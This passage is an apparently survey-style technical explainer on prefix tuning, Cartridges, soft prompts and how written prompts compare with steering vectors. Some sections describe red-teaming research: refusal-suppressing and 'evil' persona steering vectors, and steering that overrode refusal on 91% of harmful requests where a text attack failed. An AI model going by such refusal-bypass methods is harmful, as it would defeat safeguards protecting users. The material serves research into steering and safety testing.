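Prefix tuning trains keys and values at every layer instead of input vectors. If keys and values are as wide as the residual stream, a prefix of 20 positions in a 32-layer model contains $20 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096$, or about 5.2 million numbers, 64 times as many as the soft prompt. Training them directly from random starting values was unstable, so Li and Liang generated the prefix with an auxiliary network, which added many parameters during training.

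*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses what is essentially a prefix to store a long document. To answer questions about a document, a model must normally keep the keys and values of all the document's tokens in memory. A Cartridge replaces them with a much shorter trained set. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which extends the method to large document collections, gives the method's usual compression as 10 to 100 times.

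Training a Cartridge to predict the document's text taught the model to recite it almost perfectly, but not to answer other questions about it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore have the model write questions and answers about short sections of the document. They then train the Cartridge so that the model's next-token probabilities match those it would give with the relevant section in its context. On average, this matched the quality of placing the whole document in the context while using 38.6 times less memory. Training took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the method is worthwhile only when many questions will be asked about the same document.

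Starting values mattered even more for Cartridges than for prompt tuning. On questions about medical records, Cartridges that started from random numbers reached 29.9% accuracy. Starting from the keys and values of random words gave 51.3%, and starting from those of the document's first words gave 55.3%. With good starting values, the researchers could train the keys and values without an auxiliary network.

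### Attention as a weighted average

Prefixes, Cartridges and soft prompts all add positions to attention. Take one head and one token of the text. Let $A_C$ be the sum of the unnormalised weights $a_j$ that the token's query gives to the text so far, and $A_P$ the same sum over the added positions. Let $o_C$ be the head's output without the prefix, and $o_P$ the weighted average of the prefix's values alone. The head's output with the prefix is

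$$o = \frac{A_C\,o_C + A_P\,o_P}{A_C + A_P} = (1-\lambda)\,o_C + \lambda\,o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{A_P}{A_C + A_P}.$$

*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) describes prefix tuning as the original attention and a separate prefix attention running in parallel.

Suppose two text tokens have weights 1 and 3, so they receive 25% and 75% of the attention. Adding a prefix position with weight 4 brings the total to 8. This halves the tokens' shares to 12.5% and 37.5%, but their ratio is still 1 to 3. If the output without the prefix was $(1,3)$ and the prefix's value is $(5,1)$, the new output is their midpoint, $(3,2)$.

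The prefix's share depends on the query, so the same prefix can affect some tokens more than others. If another token gives the text the same weights but gives the prefix a weight of only 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the output is $(1.8,2.6)$. Both outputs lie on the line between $(1,3)$ and $(5,1)$. The prefix's keys determine how far each token's output moves along this line towards $(5,1)$, the endpoint set by the prefix's values. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study of trained Cartridges, therefore describes the keys as "shareable routers".

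A long text can dilute the prefix. If every position gets equal weight, 20 prefix positions receive 20% of the attention when the text has 80 tokens, but only 1% when it has 1,980. Training can counteract this by producing prefix keys that match the queries better than the text's keys do. But a larger share for the prefix leaves less for the input, a trade-off that *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes as a basic weakness of the method.

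### Limits within one layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive two limits from this weighted average. First, if a head attends three times as much to one word as to another, no prefix in the same layer can change that ratio. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys.

The second limit is that a single prefix position can only add the same vector to every token, in varying amounts. A prefix of $n$ positions can add different mixtures of $n$ vectors, but Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes the mixture varied little, because attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suggest this happens because each prefix vector determines both how much attention its position receives and what that position contributes.

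One experiment tested whether these limits matter, using a transformer with one layer and one attention head that had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-position prefix for the same task gave 0% accuracy. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest digits first, as it had originally.

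A prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another one-layer model on four tasks, sorting in either direction and adding 1 or 2 to every digit, without indicating which task applied. Without a prefix, the model performed each task about equally often. A one-position prefix made it perform the intended task with 90% to 98% accuracy. They think the attention layer works on all four solutions in parallel, and the prefix makes the MLP select one.

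A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 positions taught the model to sort digits and then add 1 to each, with 93% accuracy. On a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, a prefix reached only 1%. In a 4-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while LoRA with the same number of trained parameters scored 92%.

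The counting result doesn't fit the explanation about attention patterns very well. The LoRA changed only the MLPs, so it left the query and key matrices unchanged, as the prefix did, and could affect attention only through later layers. Its advantage more likely comes from the second limit, since a changed MLP can treat each token differently according to its content, while a prefix adds much the same vector to every token.

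Experiments on larger models also suggest that a learned prompt depends on what the model can already do. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix tuning a GPT-2 with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common answer. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning worked well at only two of the five sizes of the original T5 models, which had been trained to fill in gaps and to begin every output with a special marker. On many tasks, the other three never learned to produce a valid answer label. After further training on ordinary text, all five sizes worked reliably.

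Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a more general account. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which weighs the tasks it met in training by how well each fits the context. For tasks $\tau$, this means

$$p(y\mid P,x)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid P,x)\,p(y\mid \tau,x).$$

A prompt changes the weights $p(\tau\mid P,x)$. In the four-task model, each weight starts near 25%, and an ideal prompt would raise one to 100%. But no evidence can raise the weight of a task that started at zero, so some targets require changing the model itself. This account fits written prompts better than soft ones, because a learned vector may not match any text and the model might not treat it as evidence about the task.

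A prefix can still supply new facts. Petrov and colleagues expected that example translations in the context would not teach a model to translate into a language it had never been trained on. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. They trained a Cartridge on a 484,000-token textbook, almost four times as long as the model's context window. It worked as well as giving the model a 60,000-token version that the makers of the test had selected by hand. The model could already look up information in a text, and the Cartridge supplied the information. Translating out of an unfamiliar language may also be easier than translating into it.

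A prefix's limits can also be useful. As Eyuboglu and colleagues increased the size of a LoRA trained on a document, the model's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a Cartridge, which is a trained prefix, it fell only to 54.3%. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested it on textbooks, where the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 and the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.3. The difference was small on most of the other question sets.

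### How depth loosens the limits

In a deeper model, what a prefix adds at one layer can change the attention pattern at the next. Write $t_i$ for the first layer's output at token $i$ without the prefix, $\mu$ for the vector the prefix contributes, and $\lambda_i$ for the prefix's share at that token. With the prefix, the output is $(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i+\lambda_i\,\mu$. If $H=W_Q^\top W_K$ combines the second layer's query and key matrices, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

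$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu+\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu.$$

If $\lambda$ is the same at every token, the last two terms add equally to every score and cancel in the softmax. The second term adds more to the scores of tokens whose keys match $\mu$. A steering vector redirects attention in the same way, by shifting the query.

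Suppose token $i$ originally gives two earlier tokens scores of 0 and 2, so the second receives 7.4 times as much attention as the first. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5 throughout, and let $\mu^\top H t_j$ be 10 for the first token and 0 for the second. The original scores shrink to a quarter of their size, becoming 0 and 0.5, and the new term adds 2.5 to the first. The scores are now 2.5 and 0.5, so the first token receives 7.4 times as much attention as the second.

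Petrov and colleagues still expect a prefix to be weaker than fine-tuning. Each new term in the formula depends on the text at only one position, whereas fine-tuning can change $H$ and so make the score depend in a new way on both tokens together. But their calculation leaves out MLPs, residual connections and normalisation, and the MLPs could turn a constant addition into changes that vary with the text. They describe most of their experiments as toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

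*PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that longer prefixes changed a real model's attention patterns more. It concludes that an inability to change attention is not why prefix tuning performs badly.

### What suitable weights would allow

A soft prompt can control far more if researchers can choose the model's weights as well as the prompt. A single ordinary token from a vocabulary of $V$ can select at most $V$ different continuations. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that outputs whichever sequence a single learned vector encodes, so that vector can select any of the $V^N$ sequences of $N$ tokens. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and sequences of length five, that is 100,000 continuations instead of ten.

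Real models can use some of this capacity. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a frozen transformer can be built to compute any function to a chosen precision, given the right prompt. The model stores all possible functions to that precision, and the prompt selects one. Higher precision requires a deeper model. The paper also proves a limit for one-layer models, using two examples that share a token but require different outputs there. These outputs are hard to produce because the shared token has the same query in both examples, so the prefix's term in the weighted average pulls both outputs towards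 the same vector.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, found a more efficient construction. They use each prefix position to store one point $p_k$ and the desired output there, $f(p_k)$. For an input $x$ of length one, the attention head computes

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{\kappa\,x^\top p_k}\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\,x^\top p_k}}.$$

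This is an average of the stored outputs, with the most weight on the points nearest to $x$. Raising $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on closer points, and a longer prefix stores more points. One head can therefore approximate any continuous function of a single input vector of length one. For sequences of $T$ vectors, $T+2$ layers are enough.

The result is consistent with the earlier limits because the model's weights prevent the input from attending to itself. In the weighted average, $\lambda$ is 1, so there is no useful attention pattern within the text to change. Petrov and colleagues say that weights like those in their construction for sequences are highly unlikely to arise from training on real data.

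The construction may also need extremely long prefixes. For inputs on a sphere of dimension $m$, the bound on prefix length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. With $m=8$, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$. A transformer trained normally would need about $2^8$ times as many parameters for the same improvement. The bound may be far from tight, but the theorem shows only that a suitable model and prefix exist, so it gives little idea of what a prompt can do in an already trained model.

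### Distilling reinforcement learning into a soft prompt

Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues took public pairs of models from before and after this training and tested whether a soft prompt could give the earlier model the later one's ability. This is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

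The teacher answered questions in its field, and the researchers normally kept the answers that passed an automatic check. They then trained 256 vectors on those answers, with the student frozen, and placed them in the system message before the question. They measured success by recovery, the share of the teacher's gain that the prompted student achieved:

$$R=\frac{\text{prompted student}-\text{student}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student}}.$$

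The study covered 23 settings in mathematics, programming and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. The models had 7 to 35 billion parameters. Recovery was at least 90% in 22 settings, and the prompted student matched or beat its teacher in 15. The table gives examples, with scores in percent.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Teacher's score | Student with prompt | Recovery |
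|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-RL | 76.5 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 96% |
| Mathematics | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 97% |
| Programming | Nemotron-Cascade-8B-CodeRL | 55.7 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 101% |
| Programming | MiMo-7B-RL | 50.2 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 88% |
| Fixing software bugs | DeepSWE-Preview | 24.9 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 108% |
| Fixing software bugs | SkyRL-Agent-7b-v0 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 157% |
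| Command-line tasks | TMax-27B | 43.5 | 46.1 | 48.7 | 200% |

The settings with large gains are the most informative. TMax-27B's 200% recovery is based on 89 tasks with three attempts each. The student succeeded in 116 of the 267 attempts, the teacher in 123 and the prompted student in 130, so chance could easily explain the differences. DeepSWE's 19-point gain is much harder to explain by chance.

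The recovery figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best point in training by its score on the test questions. In a separate run on GPT-OSS, recovery was 92.6% at its best and 85.7% at the end of training. In one of the 22 successful settings, the Nemotron model for fixing bugs, the prompted student also received the teacher's predictions of where the bugs were. The unprompted student did not, so the 92% recovery in this setting doesn't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

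Much shorter prompts kept a good part of the gain. On GPT-OSS mathematics, two vectors (5,760 numbers in total) recovered 51% of the gain, eight recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Recovery reached 93% with 256 vectors but fell to 88% with 512. Checking the training answers wasn't essential. A prompt trained on a set in which 69% of the answers were correct recovered 91%, compared with 96% for one trained on correct answers alone.

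A LoRA with about 10% more parameters than the 256-vector prompt also recovered 96%. On the counting task, by contrast, LoRA succeeded where a prefix failed. A plausible reason for the difference is that the GPT-OSS student already had the necessary mathematical skills, and reinforcement learning mainly changed how it used them. The study doesn't test this directly.

### Combining prompts from different fields

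Operators can also join several soft prompts end to end, though soft prompts are harder to combine than Cartridges. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two Cartridges, trained separately on different company reports, worked together without further training. A Cartridge's keys and values are fixed, but the model computes those of a soft prompt. When two soft prompts are joined, the second prompt's positions attend to the first, so the second prompt's keys and values in later layers differ from those it had in training.

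Zhang and colleagues trained one soft prompt for each of four fields on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. To prepare these prompts for use together, they placed 128 to 256 tokens from other questions in front of the prompt in half of the training examples. With the optimiser and the order of the prompts unchanged, this extra text raised the combined prompts' average score from 64.5 to 66.6. A different optimiser raised it to 67.7.

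| Method | Average over four fields |
|---|---|
| Student without a prompt | 50.4 |
| Each field's own soft prompt | 65.4 |
| Each field's own teacher | 66.6 |
| Best merge of LoRA adapters | 66.2 |
| Distillation of all teachers into one model's weights | 67.8 |
| All four soft prompts joined | 67.8 |

The joined prompts affected scores outside their own fields. The science score was 49.2 with the science prompt alone and 57.8 with all four. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.5 points but raised the programming score by 1.9. Training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place gave a lower final average, 65.2.

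On six tests outside the four fields, the student averaged 56.6 with the joined prompts, 53.5 after distillation into its weights, and 50.3 in its original form. Removing the prompts restores the original student exactly, but its behaviour on unrelated tasks can change while they are attached. The only safety test measured whether it refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones.

These results come from one model and four fields. Zhang and colleagues also chose the optimiser and learning rate using the instruction-following test, whose score is included in the average. Each additional prompt takes up another 256 positions in the context, and a prompt works only with the model it was trained on.

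### How one mathematics prompt works

To see what a soft prompt changes, Zhang and colleagues examined the one for GPT-OSS mathematics. The teacher, the student and the prompted student each answered 100 new questions twice. The researchers then ran the models over the same written answers and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. They measured the difference between the teacher $T$ and another model $A$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

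$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,A)=\sum_w T(w)\log\frac{T(w)}{A(w)},$$

which is zero when the two models give every token $w$ the same probability.

On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt reduced the student's average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It closed 86.5% on answers written by the student or the prompted student, so the result didn't depend on who wrote the answers. The vectors' random starting values had closed only 2%.

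A prompt can reduce divergence by a larger proportion than it reduces the differences in probability. Suppose the teacher gives "But" a probability of 0.6 and "Thus" 0.4, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt that moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5 removes three quarters of the difference in probability but 95% of the divergence. For small differences, divergence grows with the square of the difference. If every difference had shrunk by the same proportion, an 86.8% reduction in divergence would mean that each difference had shrunk by about 64%.

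The soft prompt mostly raised the probability of question marks, "But" and "Check", and lowered that of "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. The student, which had tended to state an intermediate result and move on, now more often questioned the result first, as the teacher did. Zhang and colleagues also tried written instructions, two that told the student to check intermediate results and one that was neutral. These closed at most 2.1% of the gap, and raising the model's reasoning-effort setting closed none of it.

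A soft prompt can affect an answer in two ways. The answer's tokens can attend to the prompt directly, or the question's tokens can attend to it and pass on its influence. Zhang and colleagues stopped some tokens from attending to the prompt and measured how much of the reduction in divergence remained.

| Tokens that could attend to the prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Answer tokens only | 80% |
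| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from answer tokens attending to the prompt as the model generates them, mainly in early layers. The first two percentages add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly duplicate each other.

The prompt's contribution also varied between answer tokens. When the researchers replaced each answer token's contribution from the prompt at one early layer with the average over all answer tokens, the share of the improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%. Petrov and colleagues had found that the direction of a prefix's contribution hardly changed from one input to another. The two findings may still be compatible, because averaging removes differences in the contribution's size as well as its direction.

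All of this concerns a single prompt, and nobody has traced how several joined prompts act. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and the tests of the two routes used only 60 answers, cut off after 4,096 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the prompt vectors of six models with the embeddings of ordinary words. Between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still closest to the word they had started from. In five of the models, however, the vectors had moved far from that word, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34. At 0.3, the starting word accounts for 9% of the vector's squared length. It can still be the nearest word because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity close to zero.

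GPT-OSS was the exception, because its trained vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their starting words, a turn of less than 3 degrees. Yet the starting vectors closed 2% of the gap and the trained ones closed 86.8%, so nearly all of the effect came from small changes in direction, changes in length, or both. A list of the nearest words would not show these changes, since it would contain almost the same random words that training started from.

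## Could a written prompt do the same?

A written prompt could replace a steering vector by putting the model into the same internal state, or by leading to the same kind of answer through a different state. A proof published in 2026 shows that a prompt can almost never reproduce the steered state exactly. Reproducing the behaviour is much easier. In one experiment, a 20-token text made a model answer in German almost as reliably as the steering vector it imitated.

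### Why no prompt gives exactly the steered state

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) treat the model as a function from prompts to activations. This function would be surjective if prompts could produce every possible activation. They ask whether prompts can produce the activations that steering produces.

The argument starts with the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about $10^{5000}$. Even without a limit, one could list and number all prompts, so they are countable. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation at its last token. The activation space is continuous, so prompts can produce only a countable set of its points, and no prompt produces the rest.

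If an operator adds a random vector to one of these points, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. Mathematicians say that such an event "almost surely" doesn't happen.

Real steering vectors aren't random. A difference in means comes from the model's own activations, so some hidden relation between the two might make matches likely. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights $\Theta$ as random instead. They compare the steered activation $\tilde r_i$ at position $i$ of one prompt with the ordinary activation $r'_k$ at position $k$ of another:

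$$g(\Theta)=\lVert r'_k(\Theta)-\tilde r_i(\Theta)\rVert^2.$$

The states match when $g$ is zero. If the MLPs use a smooth nonlinear function, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw almost surely misses it. For example, $x^2-4$ is zero only at $-2$ and $2$. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights for which $g$ is positive.

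One such setting sets every weight to zero except those that encode position. Each activation then depends only on its position, and the steering vector depends only on the lengths of the texts used to compute it. If $i$ and $k$ differ, a match would require every positive text to be $k$ tokens long and every negative text to be $i$ tokens long. The texts in real collections vary in length, so $g$ is positive. Other settings cover the cases where the positions are the same.

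The probability that a given candidate prompt produces a match is therefore zero when the initial weights come from a continuous distribution. The probability that any candidate produces one is also zero, because there are countably many prompts, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had used the same method in 2025 to prove that two different prompts almost surely give different activations, and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. Mishra and colleagues use that result to extend their own to trained models.

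An operator could still force a match by subtracting one prompt's activation from another's and using the result as the steering vector. The last theorem shows that if the operator then adds the same vector at the next token, the two states almost surely differ there. For a prompt to have the same effect as steering through a whole answer, the two states would have to match by chance at each new token.

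### Inversion tests on three small models

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

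SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. With steered activations it failed at the first token every time, because no token came close to a match. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Raising the steering coefficient didn't bring other tokens closer.

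They interpret this as a sign that steering shifts activations in an unnatural way. A simpler explanation is that the steering vector is nearly at right angles to the differences between tokens' activations. Suppose the original token's activation is $(0,0)$, another token's is $(3,0)$, and steering adds $(0,10)$. The steered activation is 10 away from the original and 10.4 away from the other token, and the original would remain the nearest however far steering moved the activation in that direction. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it can't test prompts that ask for the behaviour by adding words, as people usually do.

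In a second test, the researchers put up to 64 examples of the unwanted behaviour before a question and measured how far the activations at the question and answer were from the steered ones. In Llama, the distance grew with the number of examples, even at 32 and 64, where the model began to show the behaviour. In the other two models, it stayed level or rose slightly. However, a long prefix also changes the topic and shifts the position of every later token, so the total distance can grow even if the part related to the behaviour moves towards its steered value.

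In a smaller check, the researchers showed Llama a steered answer and told it to copy the text. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Because different activations can produce the same text, a mismatch in activations doesn't show whether a prompt can produce the behaviour.

### What exact equality leaves open

The proof applies to a steering vector of any size. Even if the vector were a billion times smaller than the activation, too small to change a single word, almost surely no prompt would produce exactly the same state. In practice, though, a prompt only needs to produce a state close enough to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

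Ordinary prompts that serve the same purpose also fail to produce exactly equal activations. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, "Answer in German" and "Please reply in German" almost surely give different activations, though either instruction can get a model to reply in German.

The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A model of width 2,048 that stores 16 bits per number has at most $2^{32{,}768}$ possible activations at one layer and position. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2^{33{,}900}$ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share an activation. With rounding, counting alone can no longer rule out a prompt that matches a steered state, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding, but they repeated the tests on a version of Llama with weights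 rounded to 4 bits and got similar results.

The researchers warn safety testers that if steering makes a model misbehave, this doesn't show that a user could get the same result by typing. One of their comparisons supports the warning. On a version of Llama 3 8B that developers had trained to resist changes to its activations, steering got past refusal on 91% of harmful requests, while a simple text-only attack that worked on most other models succeeded on none. The researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a lenient test. The failure of one text also doesn't show that every text would fail. In places, the paper goes further and claims that no real prompt produces steered behaviour, which doesn't follow from a theorem about states.

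### A text that reproduces German steering

In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text that has the same effect as a given steering vector. The vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on German and English question-and-answer pairs. Akar added it at four layers, only at the chat-format tokens between the user's question and the model's answer, and recorded the resulting activations as a target. A search program then changed a 20-token suffix after the question, one token at a time, to bring the unsteered model's activations at those chat-format tokens as close to the target as possible.

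The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four models then answered in German. The first two columns give results for 30 English questions, each with its own suffix. For the last column, Akar trained one suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones.

| Model | Search from a row of x's | Search from "Please answer in German" | One suffix, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 |
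| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7 | 93.3 | – |

In Gemma, steering at the same positions produced German on 27 of 30 questions, compared with 26 for the suffixes. Text and steering matched less closely for a second behaviour in the thesis.

The search never reached the target exactly, which is consistent with the proof and shows that a text can reproduce a behaviour without an exact match. In the runs that trained one suffix for many questions, the distance to the target fell quickly at first and changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. Learned vectors in place of the 20 tokens came closer. At half the usual steering strength, they produced German in 96.7% of Gemma's answers, compared with 53.3% for text suffixes, so restricting the suffix to real tokens made it less effective.

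A short instruction will usually get an answer in German without a search program. The result is interesting because the search only compared activations at a few positions, without using the model's answers. It worked better than searching for a suffix that made the model begin with a fixed German sentence. That method succeeded on 36.7% of questions in Gemma and 83.3% in Qwen3-1.7B.

Akar also reversed the procedure, making a new steering vector from the difference between Gemma's activations with and without a suffix. This vector produced German 80% of the time when averaged over all 30 questions and added at twice its natural size. Using a separate vector for each question produced German only 63.3% of the time, probably because averaging removes what is particular to one question.

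Closeness to the target doesn't explain all the results. The suffix trained on many questions for Gemma-2-2B worked on only 5% of questions when Akar moved it to the larger Gemma-2-9B. In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search. The final suffix worked on 100% of questions in the larger model, although its distance to the target was about the same as without the rewrite. The fluent version was presumably a request for German in words that work on any model.

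The thesis also tests an easier kind of imitation than the one in the proof. Mishra and colleagues steer every token, while Akar's suffixes only had to match steering at the few tokens just before the answer. When Akar placed the text before the question instead, success in Gemma was 60% with the same target, and 33.3% when the text also had to match steering at the question's tokens. The samples are small and most results come from one run of a random search, so differences of a few points mean little.

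German is also easy to name in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues studied a mathematics soft prompt that changed habits that are harder to name. Their written instructions closed at most 2.1% of the gap that the soft prompt was trained to close. A search might find better text, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Prompts as vector additions

Changing a word in a prompt is equivalent to steering at the embedding step. If a prompt begins with "Hate", adding the embedding of "Love" minus the embedding of "Hate" at that position gives the model exactly the input that "Love" would have given. To add an instruction, an operator can put blank tokens at the front of the prompt and add to each one the embedding of an instruction word minus the embedding of a blank. A written prompt is therefore an activation addition at layer 0, with a different vector at each position.

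This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the operator adds one vector at every token. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" to the whole text would turn the first word from "Hate" into "Love" but move the other words to points that belong to no token. Nearly all vectors would move a word to such a point even if added at a single position, because there are only countably many differences between token embeddings.

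Function vectors connect written prompts to steering vectors. A prompt such as "hot: cold, old:" shows a model by example that it should give antonyms. By the last token, the model's activations contain enough information about the task to produce "new". Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of selected attention heads at that token to make a function vector. They showed in 2023 that adding this vector tends to make the model give the antonym of a new word without any examples. A task vector is similar but is made from the whole activation at one layer.

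In these cases one vector replaces a written list of examples, but it may not recreate the state that the examples produce. The function vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were far larger than the change that examples naturally make to that state.

### Steering and examples as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two methods by their effect on the output. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as a persona it should adopt, against the alternative $c'$. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a context $x$:

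$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the belief before any context. The second is the evidence from the context. If each example counted equally, $N$ examples would add evidence in proportion to $N$. Earlier studies found that later examples add less, so the equation has $N^{1-\delta}$ in place of $N$, where $\delta$ is a discount.

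For steering, they assume that the model represents the concept along one direction, and that the log odds rise in proportion to the activation's component along it. Adding $\alpha s$ then raises the log odds by a fixed amount per unit of $\alpha$, whatever the text. Because this shift doesn't depend on the context, they describe it as a change to the prior. The full model is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=b+a\alpha+\gamma N^{1-\delta},$$

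where $b$ is the original prior, $a$ is the effect of steering and $\gamma$ is the effect of examples.

Suppose $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$. Without steering, the log odds reach zero when $\sqrt N=4$, so the model needs 16 examples to have a 50% chance of showing the behaviour. With a steering coefficient of 1 it needs 4, and with a coefficient of $-1$ it needs 36. Steering can therefore change the output probability by the same amount as a certain number of written examples. Near the threshold, a small change in either can alter the behaviour sharply. With 4 examples, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 12% to 50%.

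Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked Llama whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 example questions with answers that fit the persona. They steered with difference-in-means vectors and fitted the model's four constants to the average probability of the answer matching the persona. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured values, and predictions of the number of examples needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97.

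These predictions are good for only four constants, but they are of averages, which can follow a smooth curve even when many inputs depart from it. The researchers report that the model fits averages better than individual answers. Their theory implies that steering shifts every input by the same amount in the same direction, but in Braun's tests of a different Llama model, about a third of inputs moved the wrong way.

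The fit supports the claim that the effects of the two methods add on the log-odds scale, but it doesn't show that steering changes the prior in particular. Because the terms are added together, $a\alpha$ could equally count as evidence from imaginary extra examples. The additive pattern also broke under very strong steering, vectors usually worked at only one or a few layers, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The main tests offered only two answers.

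Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples can't be equivalent mechanisms, because steering puts the model into internal states that no examples produce. The two papers are compatible if this objection applies only to internal states and Bigelow and colleagues' predictions apply only to how likely an answer is, since different internal states can make an answer equally likely.

### Steering trained to imitate a prompt

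*Steer Like the LLM* starts with a prompt and trains vectors to match it, rather than looking for a prompt that matches a vector. A model first writes an answer under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and then processes the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's effect there. Adding exactly these differences to the unprompted activations would reproduce the prompted ones, so every prompt is equivalent to adding a set of vectors, which generally differ from token to token.

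The sizes of these differences vary widely. The prompt changes some tokens strongly and hardly affects others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. The researchers therefore keep a single direction $z$ per layer but compute the strength from the activation itself:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w^\top h+b)\,z.$$

If $w^\top h+b$ is 3 at one token and $-1$ at another, steering adds $3\alpha z$ at the first and nothing at the second. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. It uses only answers in which the prompt succeeded, so steering can in principle be more reliable than the prompt.

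The paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the method on three personas: evil, flattering and prone to making things up. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
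|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant push trained on prompted activations, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
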